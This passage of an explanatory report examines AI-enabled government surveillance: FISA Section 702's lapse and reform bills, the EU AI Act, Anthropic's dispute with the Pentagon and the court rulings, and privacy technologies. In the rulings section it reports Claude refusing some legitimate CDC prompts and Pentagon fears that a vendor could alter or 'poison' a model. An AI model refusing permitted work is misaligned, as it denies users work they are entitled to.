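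In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's own figures show that searches about Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law in 2024, so better rules may explain part of the drop. But the 2025 figure was 34 percent higher than the 2024 figure, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase. In 2025 the FBI also closed an office that monitored abuses of Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

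AI could make the number of searches a poor measure of how many Americans the government looks at. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans from foreign intelligence programs. Rules about searching for an American are easy to apply when an agent types in her name. They might be harder to apply if an analyst instead asks an AI system to summarize what people are writing about a planned protest, because the answer could describe a hundred Americans whom nobody searched for by name. Whether that would count as one search, a hundred or none depends on definitions that the surveillance court may have interpreted in secret.

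### Why collection continues after the law lapsed

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, its first lapse, apart from very short gaps, since Congress passed it in 2008. Privacy was only part of the reason. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The same bill would have stopped the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate refused to take up the bill. House Democrats then opposed even a three-week extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted against the extension, which Locke Step attributes to the lack of a warrant requirement.

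The surveillance did not stop, because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. The current one, from March 2026, runs until about March 17, 2027. Companies still have to obey the government's orders, and the surveillance court can punish them if they don't. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that once the current approval expires, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. It would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one.

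In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702 by December 9. Some supporters want to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. They include Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who wants Congress to act before his party takes control of both chambers in January. He expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". More than two dozen groups, including EFF and the Brennan Center, oppose the plan because they want a separate debate and a vote on requiring warrants. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* describes their letter, which gives cheaper AI analysis as a reason to act now. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defense bill.

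### What the bills would change

Four bills would limit one or both of these ways around a warrant. For the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the table uses the 2024 and 2023 versions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026), in an analysis opposing both bills, says the 2026 versions largely repeat the earlier ones.

| Bill | Records bought from brokers | Searches for Americans in Section 702 data | Progress |
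|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Agencies could not buy certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain | No change | Passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up |
| SAFE Act | Restricts purchases of Americans' data | Agencies could run a search, but would need a court's approval to read the messages it found | Congress rejected the 2024 version; sponsors reintroduced it in 2026 |
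| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Restricts purchases and extends warrant rules to more kinds of data | Agencies would generally need a warrant before running the search | Pending |
| Surveillance Accountability Act | Federal law enforcement would need probable cause to access private digital data | The same requirement would apply to law enforcement | In a House committee since April 2026 |

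Any of the first three would probably stop the agency from buying the woman's location records without a warrant. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes the Surveillance Accountability Act as applying to federal law enforcement, so the act might not stop a military intelligence agency from buying the records.

Unlike the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act would still let an agent find out quickly whether the database contained messages to or from an American. The agent would have to go to court only to read them. This would preserve an early warning for investigators, but the government could also learn that someone had been in touch with a foreign target, which may be sensitive in itself if the person is a journalist or a lawyer.

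These bills mainly regulate access to data, but AI can also draw conclusions from public information. An agency that used a language model to work out who wrote a critical post on a public forum would not have to buy private records or search Section 702 data. A ban on new purchases would also let agencies keep the records they already hold. Congress would have to require agencies to delete those records, or limit what they may use AI to look for.

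### What a warrant requirement would cost

Security officials say that Section 702 produces intelligence they could not easily replace. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the government claims more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. In the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warns that losing or reducing these powers would increase the risk to American forces.

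These are good arguments for spying on foreigners abroad, which most critics of Section 702 also accept, but much weaker ones against requiring a warrant for Americans' messages. The briefing figure covers everything collected under the program, so it doesn't show how much came from searches for Americans.

Individual court orders for 350,000 foreign targets would mean about 1,400 applications every working day. Many would fail, since a foreigner can have useful information without being anyone's agent. Warrants for the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 would have meant only about 30 a day. That would still be a lot of work for lawyers and judges, but the government could plausibly pay for it. The FBI has already cut its searches by 94 percent since 2022, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were not essential.

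The time it takes to get a warrant is a more serious objection if an attack may be hours away. But courts already allow searches without a warrant in an emergency, and Kagan's opinion leaves that exception in place for phone location records. Congress could write a similar exception for Section 702, with a judge reviewing the search afterwards.

A warrant requirement would hurt investigations most in their early stages. If a foreign hacker mentions an American hospital in a message, an FBI agent might want to search for the hospital's name to see whether the hacker has already broken in, but one mention may not amount to probable cause. The hospital could consent to the search, but asking takes time and might reveal a secret source. The FBI would lose some leads. Civil-liberties advocates accept this loss because the same freedom to follow weak leads let the FBI search for protesters and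 campaign donors.

The benefits and drawbacks of legal restrictions are harder to separate when police buy location records. No judge could find probable cause to search the records of everyone in a city, so a warrant requirement would end such searches, and police would lose a way of finding suspects they know nothing about. A geofence warrant might let them search a small area for a short time, as they did in Midlothian, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that such warrants are unconstitutionally broad, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not settled the question. A ban on government purchases would also leave brokers free to sell the same records to private buyers, including ones working for a foreign government.

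The lapse has not yet tested the officials' warnings. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of foreign messages collected. This is expected while the old court approval lasts, so it does not show that the country can do without Section 702. Clayton worries that communications companies may stop cooperating if Congress waits. McDaniel reports that people on all sides expect a legal challenge by the companies to fail, though the government might lose access to some messages while the courts decide the case.

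### Europe's rules on biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some uses of AI regardless of how the authorities obtained the data. It generally forbids police to use real-time facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places. Police may still use these systems to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, national law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

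The rules for recorded footage, which do not yet apply, are looser. Police will have up to 48 hours to request approval, and will not need approval when they first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. This leaves more room for surveillance that AI makes cheap, since recordings of a protest are just as useful the next day.

The Act also bans the use of biometric data, such as a person's face, to infer political opinions or religion. The ban would not protect the woman with the weather app, because her location records are not biometric data. It also would not cover a language model that guessed her politics from her writing. European data-protection law separately limits how companies and police can handle such information, so this gap in protection is smaller than it would be in the United States.

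The AI Act's largest exception is for systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor operates them. If an intelligence agency lends its facial recognition system to the police for an ordinary investigation, the Act applies to that use. But if the agency uses the system only for national security, it can identify everyone at a protest in real time without violating the Act. Any limit has to come from national law or European human rights law.

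## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law does not restrict a use of AI, an AI supplier can try to do so by refusing to sell its system for that use. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating Anthropic a security risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws.

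### How the usage limits worked

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

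Anthropic wrote the usage policy, and the companies that ran the platforms agreed to it. The policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence, for offensive hacking and for some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

For ordinary customers, Anthropic also backs up its policy by training Claude to behave as people intend and by running software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the software only gives each prompt a risk score and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model after delivering it.

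Suppose a military analyst asked Claude Gov to rank the residents of a city by how many protests they had attended. If the model complied, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon reported itself or an insider spoke up, and an official who reveals classified work without permission risks prosecution.

Even asking questions can be risky for a vendor. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with a software supplier. Lin found no sign that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat.

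A vendor that learned of a breach could sue, but it would have to prove what happened on a classified network. It could also refuse to supply the next model, though the Pentagon would still have the current one.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

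In emails to Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Research could make Claude more reliable for both uses, but it would not close the gap in surveillance law.

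The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared. In February a spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If existing rules forbade everything Anthropic was worried about, its two restrictions would not have limited the Pentagon any further and would have gained Anthropic very little. The restrictions mattered for uses that the Pentagon considered lawful but Anthropic considered unacceptable. Analyzing location records bought from a data broker could easily be one of them.

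Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On February 26, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

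### The designation

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this broader ban.

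The justification followed in a four-page memo dated March 2, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Yet on March 4 Michael, who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

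Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. Few companies could afford to lose that much to defend a contract term.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the measures. She also found that Anthropic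 did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, because Congress wrote that law to stop adversaries from secretly sabotaging military systems, and Anthropic had openly argued with the Pentagon about a contract.

By then the Pentagon had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future one. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

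The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one.

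| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, but also "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | Not for manipulation |
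| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won |

The second ruling depended heavily on how the majority read the word "manipulate." National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

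The majority also relied on instances in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that the court counted such refusals against Anthropic even though the company later resolved them. The Pentagon can fairly reply that a refusal during a battle might cause harm before anyone could fix it.

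Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Both can be right, because Lin was describing models the Pentagon already had, while Katsas was also considering how Anthropic might train its next model.

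Together, the rulings make it hard for a vendor to limit how the Pentagon uses its model. The vendor can't enforce a limit that exists only on paper once the model is on a classified network. A limit trained into the model might hold even where no outsider can see what is happening, but the Pentagon can treat that training as a reason to exclude the company. This is a serious obstacle to protecting the public by building systems that refuse improper orders.

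Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, and she did not think Congress had meant the law to work that way. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, made a similar argument in a brief in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

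On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

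### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own supply agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said was "just straight up lies". Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his memo is poor evidence of what the agreement does.

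The value of any such layer depends on who controls it and what it blocks. If the Pentagon can switch it off, it is no stronger than a promise. If OpenAI controls it and it blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful, the two could have the same dispute that Anthropic had with the Pentagon. If it blocks only what the law already forbids, it does not address gaps in the law.

OpenAI's deal also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. The Pentagon needs only one capable supplier that accepts its terms. Guariglia counted five American companies able to build frontier models. Suppose each had an 80 percent chance of insisting on the same limit, and they decided independently. The chance that all five would insist is:

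0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33

So the Pentagon would find a willing supplier about two times in three, even though each company would probably refuse. In practice, companies watch one another, so Anthropic's punishment may make its rivals more compliant, though their own employees may push the other way. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

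A company has more bargaining power if it has something its rivals can't match, but only until a competitor catches up. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is public accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defense, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If one vendor may forbid surveillance that it considers wrong, another could forbid the military to use its software to defend an ally it dislikes. Thayer (2026) argues the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts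 that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

Michael gives an example of what such control might involve. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a strict policy with exceptions by phone would be a bad arrangement for a navy under attack, because the captain of a warship facing a swarm of drones could hardly wait for the company to answer.

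Anthropic agrees that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. It says it was only declining to sell Claude for two purposes, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was trying to run the military, but a weaker one if the military has come to depend on Claude and no other model is as good.

The Pentagon's argument also assumes that "lawful" is a meaningful limit. Congress has not decided whether agencies may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, so agencies decide for themselves. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government's own lawyers would usually decide in secret what the clause allows, and voters can't hold elected officials accountable for a program they have never heard of.

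Anthropic's alternative has a similar weakness, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. Buying a year of location records for a whole city probably qualifies. The term less clearly covers buying one day of those records for police seeking a bomber, or summarizing public posts by 300 members of a protest group. The Pentagon and Anthropic could sincerely disagree about both. When no outsider can see how the customer uses the model, the customer's interpretation will normally prevail.

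Civil-liberties groups backed Anthropic in court. EFF joined the libertarian Cato Institute and others in one brief, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed another. They can defend a company's right to refuse without believing that its refusals are enough to protect the public. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from retaliation, but the Pentagon can still buy a model from another company that does not impose the two limits.

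### Writing the limits into law

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed an AI Guardrails Act that would put such limits into statute. The statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by switching to a more willing supplier. Officials could not bargain the limits away in contract negotiations, and no company would have to risk billions of dollars to defend them. The statute would also answer the Pentagon's main objection, since elected legislators, rather than a company, would set military policy.

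Congress would still have to do the drafting that Anthropic and the Pentagon never finished. It would need to say how many people an agency can investigate together before the work becomes mass surveillance, and whether analyzing purchased or public data counts. For weapons, it would have to say whether a person must approve each strike or only the mission, and what happens when there is no time to get approval. A law that covered only the Pentagon would leave ICE and the FBI free to do what it forbade the military to do.

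Detecting violations on a classified network would remain difficult, but Congress could require more than a vendor can. For example, a statute could let an inspector general or a judge with the right clearance read Claude Gov's risk scores.

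## What privacy and other defensive technologies can prevent

When a statute or contract forbids an agency from looking at certain information, outsiders still have to find out whether the agency obeyed. Privacy technology is meant to prevent the agency from reading the information in the first place. If it worked well enough, technical optimists could solve the problem that worries civil-liberties advocates without waiting for Congress.

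| Technology | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | A message | Scrambled text that only the recipient's device can unscramble | The company that carries the message, and anyone who can order it to hand messages over | Anyone with the sender's or recipient's unlocked phone |
| Sealed hardware | Encrypted data and a program | An encrypted result, with signed proof of which program ran | The cloud company's staff, and hackers who get into its systems | People who can tamper with the machine itself |
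| Computation on encrypted data | Encrypted data | An encrypted result | Whoever runs the computer | Whoever holds the key |
| Differential privacy | Many people's records or answers | Statistics with random errors | People who read the statistics | Whoever holds the original records, if anyone does |

### Encrypted messages and AI assistants

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, as *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains. The sender's phone scrambles the text, the messaging company passes it on, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a key that the company doesn't have. If the FBI orders the company to produce the message, the company can hand over only the scrambled version. The company usually still knows who wrote to whom and when, which may be enough to expose a journalist's source.

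AI assistants can undo some of this protection. An assistant needs readable text to summarize a conversation, so if it runs on a company's servers, the text has to leave the phone. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, worries about "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" when people had only just begun to adopt encrypted messaging.

Buterin's own solution is to run AI at home. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), he reports that a laptop with a high-end Nvidia chip produced about 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second from a model with 35 billion parameters. The model wrote a working flashcard app on its first attempt, but it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. When it kept failing at a harder programming task, Buterin sent the problem to Claude.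 So people can currently keep simple tasks such as transcription and translation entirely private, but they have to give up some privacy to use the best models.

Buterin suggests using a model on the user's laptop to remove private details from a question before sending it to a stronger model, and routing the request through a network that hides who sent it. He also wants payment systems that would prevent an AI company from linking two requests to the same customer. But what people write can still identify them. In a test by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent named two-thirds of the forum users.

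### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how such an environment can hide a customer's work from the cloud company and produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the program the customer wanted. For example, a customer could check that a server runs a language model and keeps no copy of the customer's questions.

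This protection can now run with little loss of computing performance. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced an Nvidia H100 chip's output by 4 to 8 percent. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lower figure needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a company would need at most 104 protected chips to do the work of 100 unprotected ones, compared with 143 to 167 on standard settings.

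How much protection slows a chip also depends on the job. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an unprotected chip did 45 to 70 percent more work than a protected one when a server had to keep loading different models.

Security is the bigger problem. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated the protections on current Intel and AMD server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation check while running an unprotected program, so even a customer who checked the signed statement would have been deceived. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD say they don't claim that their products stop such attacks, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust their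 cloud company.

That is a serious limitation if the customer fears the state, because the cloud company owns the building and might help an intelligence agency voluntarily or under a court order. Buterin still recommends sealed hardware because it greatly reduces how much data leaks. He is probably right for most people, because a dishonest employee or a hacker on the other side of the world can't easily open up the server.

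### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the cloud company with the data. The customer encrypts her question, the company's computers work on it without decrypting it, and only she can decrypt the answer.

As a toy example, suppose a user wants a server to add 20 and 30 without seeing either number. She adds a secret number to each, 417 to the first and 255 to the second, and sends 437 and 285. The server returns the sum, 722. She subtracts her two secret numbers, which add up to 672, and gets 50.

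Real systems use more complicated mathematics because running a language model also requires multiplication. The calculations gradually add noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server must refresh them before the noise makes the answer unreadable. Refreshing them takes a great deal of computing power.

In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, took just under 100 seconds to produce each token. At that speed, a 200-token answer, roughly a long paragraph, would take about five and a half hours. Buterin's laptop could produce 200 tokens in about two seconds, using a model with four times as many parameters. He points out that anyone who can afford to run a model the slower way on someone else's computer can also afford to run it at home.

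The technology is improving quickly, though. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an older and much smaller model, BERT-Base, in 24.6 seconds on a single chip, while the designers of the encryption method they used had reported 602 seconds. They also processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in about 22 seconds on eight chips, compared with 85 to 157 seconds on one. The Llama times cover only reading the prompt, not writing the answer. Another speedup as large as the one for BERT-Base would cut the five and a half hours to about 14 minutes, which is still too slow for a conversation but might be acceptable for a private medical question.

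### Differential privacy

Sometimes an organization needs to know how common something is, but not whom it applies to. Differential privacy lets it publish useful statistics while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular person from her data. It does this by adding enough randomness that the results would look much the same with or without her data.

Let M be the procedure that produces the results. Take any two databases, x and y, that differ in only one person's record, and any set of possible results, S. The procedure is differentially private if

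Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(y) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the results reveal nothing about any one person. With a larger ε, the results can reveal more.

Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people whether they attended a protest last year. Each person secretly uses a random device that tells her to answer truthfully with probability 3/4 and to give the opposite answer otherwise. Someone who attended says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says yes with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a protester:

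likelihood ratio = (3/4) / (1/4) = 3

ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The researchers can still work out how many people attended. If p is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is

(3/4) × p + (1/4) × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

so p = 2 × (share of "yes" answers − 1/4). If 3,000 of the 10,000 people say yes, the estimate is 2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.10, or about 1,000 protesters.

If the police seized the answers, they would learn much less about each person. Before reading a woman's answer, they would put the chance that she attended the protest at 10 percent. If she had answered yes, the chance would rise to 25 percent, because 750 of the 3,000 "yes" answers came from protesters and 2,250 from other people. She could plausibly say that the device told her to lie.

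This protection weakens if the researchers keep asking. Suppose they ask ten times, she uses the device afresh each time, and she answers yes eight times. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that she attended by 3 and each "no" divides them by 3, so the odds rise by a factor of 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729. The police could then be almost 99 percent sure. Her phone could avoid this by always repeating its first answer, but that wouldn't work for information that keeps changing, such as her location.

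The noise also makes small groups hard to study. The estimate of 1,000 protesters would typically be off by about 87 people, which hardly matters, but an estimate for a village of 100 people with 10 protesters would typically be off by about 9, which makes it useless. A University of Washington lecture lists this as an unsolved problem, since a method that hides small groups may also leave minorities out of the statistics.

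Organizations can get much more accurate results if people trust them with their real answers. In Dwork, McSherry and colleagues' *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the paper that founded the field, a trusted server stores those answers and adds noise only to the published result. With the same ε, the server's count of protesters would typically be off by about one person instead of 87. But the server would then contain a complete list of protesters, which a court could order its owner to hand over.

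The US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US government's standards agency. But customers can easily misunderstand what a company is promising. If ε is 10, a result could be up to 22,000 times as likely with one person's record as with another's, so the product would meet the definition of differential privacy while guaranteeing almost no privacy. NIST published guidelines in 2025 to help buyers evaluate such claims.

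### Where these tools fail

These technologies would do little to protect the woman with the weather app, whose location records a federal agency bought from a broker. Encrypting her connection to the app would not hide her location from the app's maker, which is the intended recipient. The maker could have designed the app to choose the right forecast on her phone without storing her movements, but then it would have had no location records to sell.

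Technology can protect people very well when a company wants to adopt it. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, which protected people from geofence warrants before the Supreme Court did. This is the best example for technical optimists, but the protection depended on a choice that Google made for its users.

People have even less control over cameras in public places, where a driver, for example, can't encrypt her license plate. Some cities, including Denver, are dropping cameras made by Flock, but Schneier on Security (2026) quotes a warning that switching to a rival, Axon, won't necessarily give residents more privacy. A city could limit the surveillance by removing the cameras or deleting the recordings quickly, and both are political decisions.

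A government can also bypass encryption by getting a message from the recipient's phone or by changing the law. The European Union's Chat Control proposal originally included scanning messages for child abuse material before phones encrypted them. The encryption would have remained technically sound, but it would no longer have kept the contents between the sender and the recipient. Because a legislature can require or forbid such scanning, civil-liberties advocates need law even to protect the technology.

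None of these tools can take back records that an agency already holds. ICE's investigative branch could run every query on its 99 million voter records through a differentially private system, but it could not then use those queries to find suspects, because the system hides what is true of each individual. An agency might use such a system to publish statistics.

The privacy technology that protects dissidents from a government can also protect a government agency from scrutiny by its AI supplier. If a police department ran a commercial AI model in sealed hardware, the developer could not see whether officers were using it to rank protesters. Anthropic already has this problem with Claude Gov, whose prompts it cannot read.

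### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Buterin thinks society should develop privacy tools and other defensive technologies faster. He set out the idea in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to favor inventions that help people defend themselves. He calls this approach d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

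His argument, which he developed further in *d/acc* (2025), starts from the balance between attack and defense. When defense is easier, small countries and communities can remain independent. When attack is easier, people fight until the strongest side rules, or accept a powerful protector who may never give up power. Better defenses would therefore make societies safer and freer.

He rejects central control because the people in charge may themselves cause the danger. He writes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, yet expects governments to exempt them from AI safety rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

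Biosecurity is the best example of this approach. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings filter their air and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. Cryptography lets the devices share warnings with little risk of exposing anyone's data. In his scenario, sixty percent of people follow simple advice, such as wearing a mask when the device beeps, and the outbreak dies out without anyone being forced to stay home.

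Some invented numbers show why 60 percent could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters cut this to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then take precautions that reduce their own risk by two-thirds, the average risk falls by 40 percent:

1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.9

Each group of infected people is now smaller than the last. If there are 1,000 cases at the start, the tenth round of infections would have about 350 instead of about 58,000. The precautions don't have to be perfect, and not everyone has to take them.

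In cybersecurity, Buterin favors software mathematically proven to do what its designers specified, and sandboxes that limit what a program can access. Guariglia makes similar recommendations. Both men distrust central control and see better engineering as a way to reduce danger without giving the government more power over what people may build.

### When attack is faster than defense

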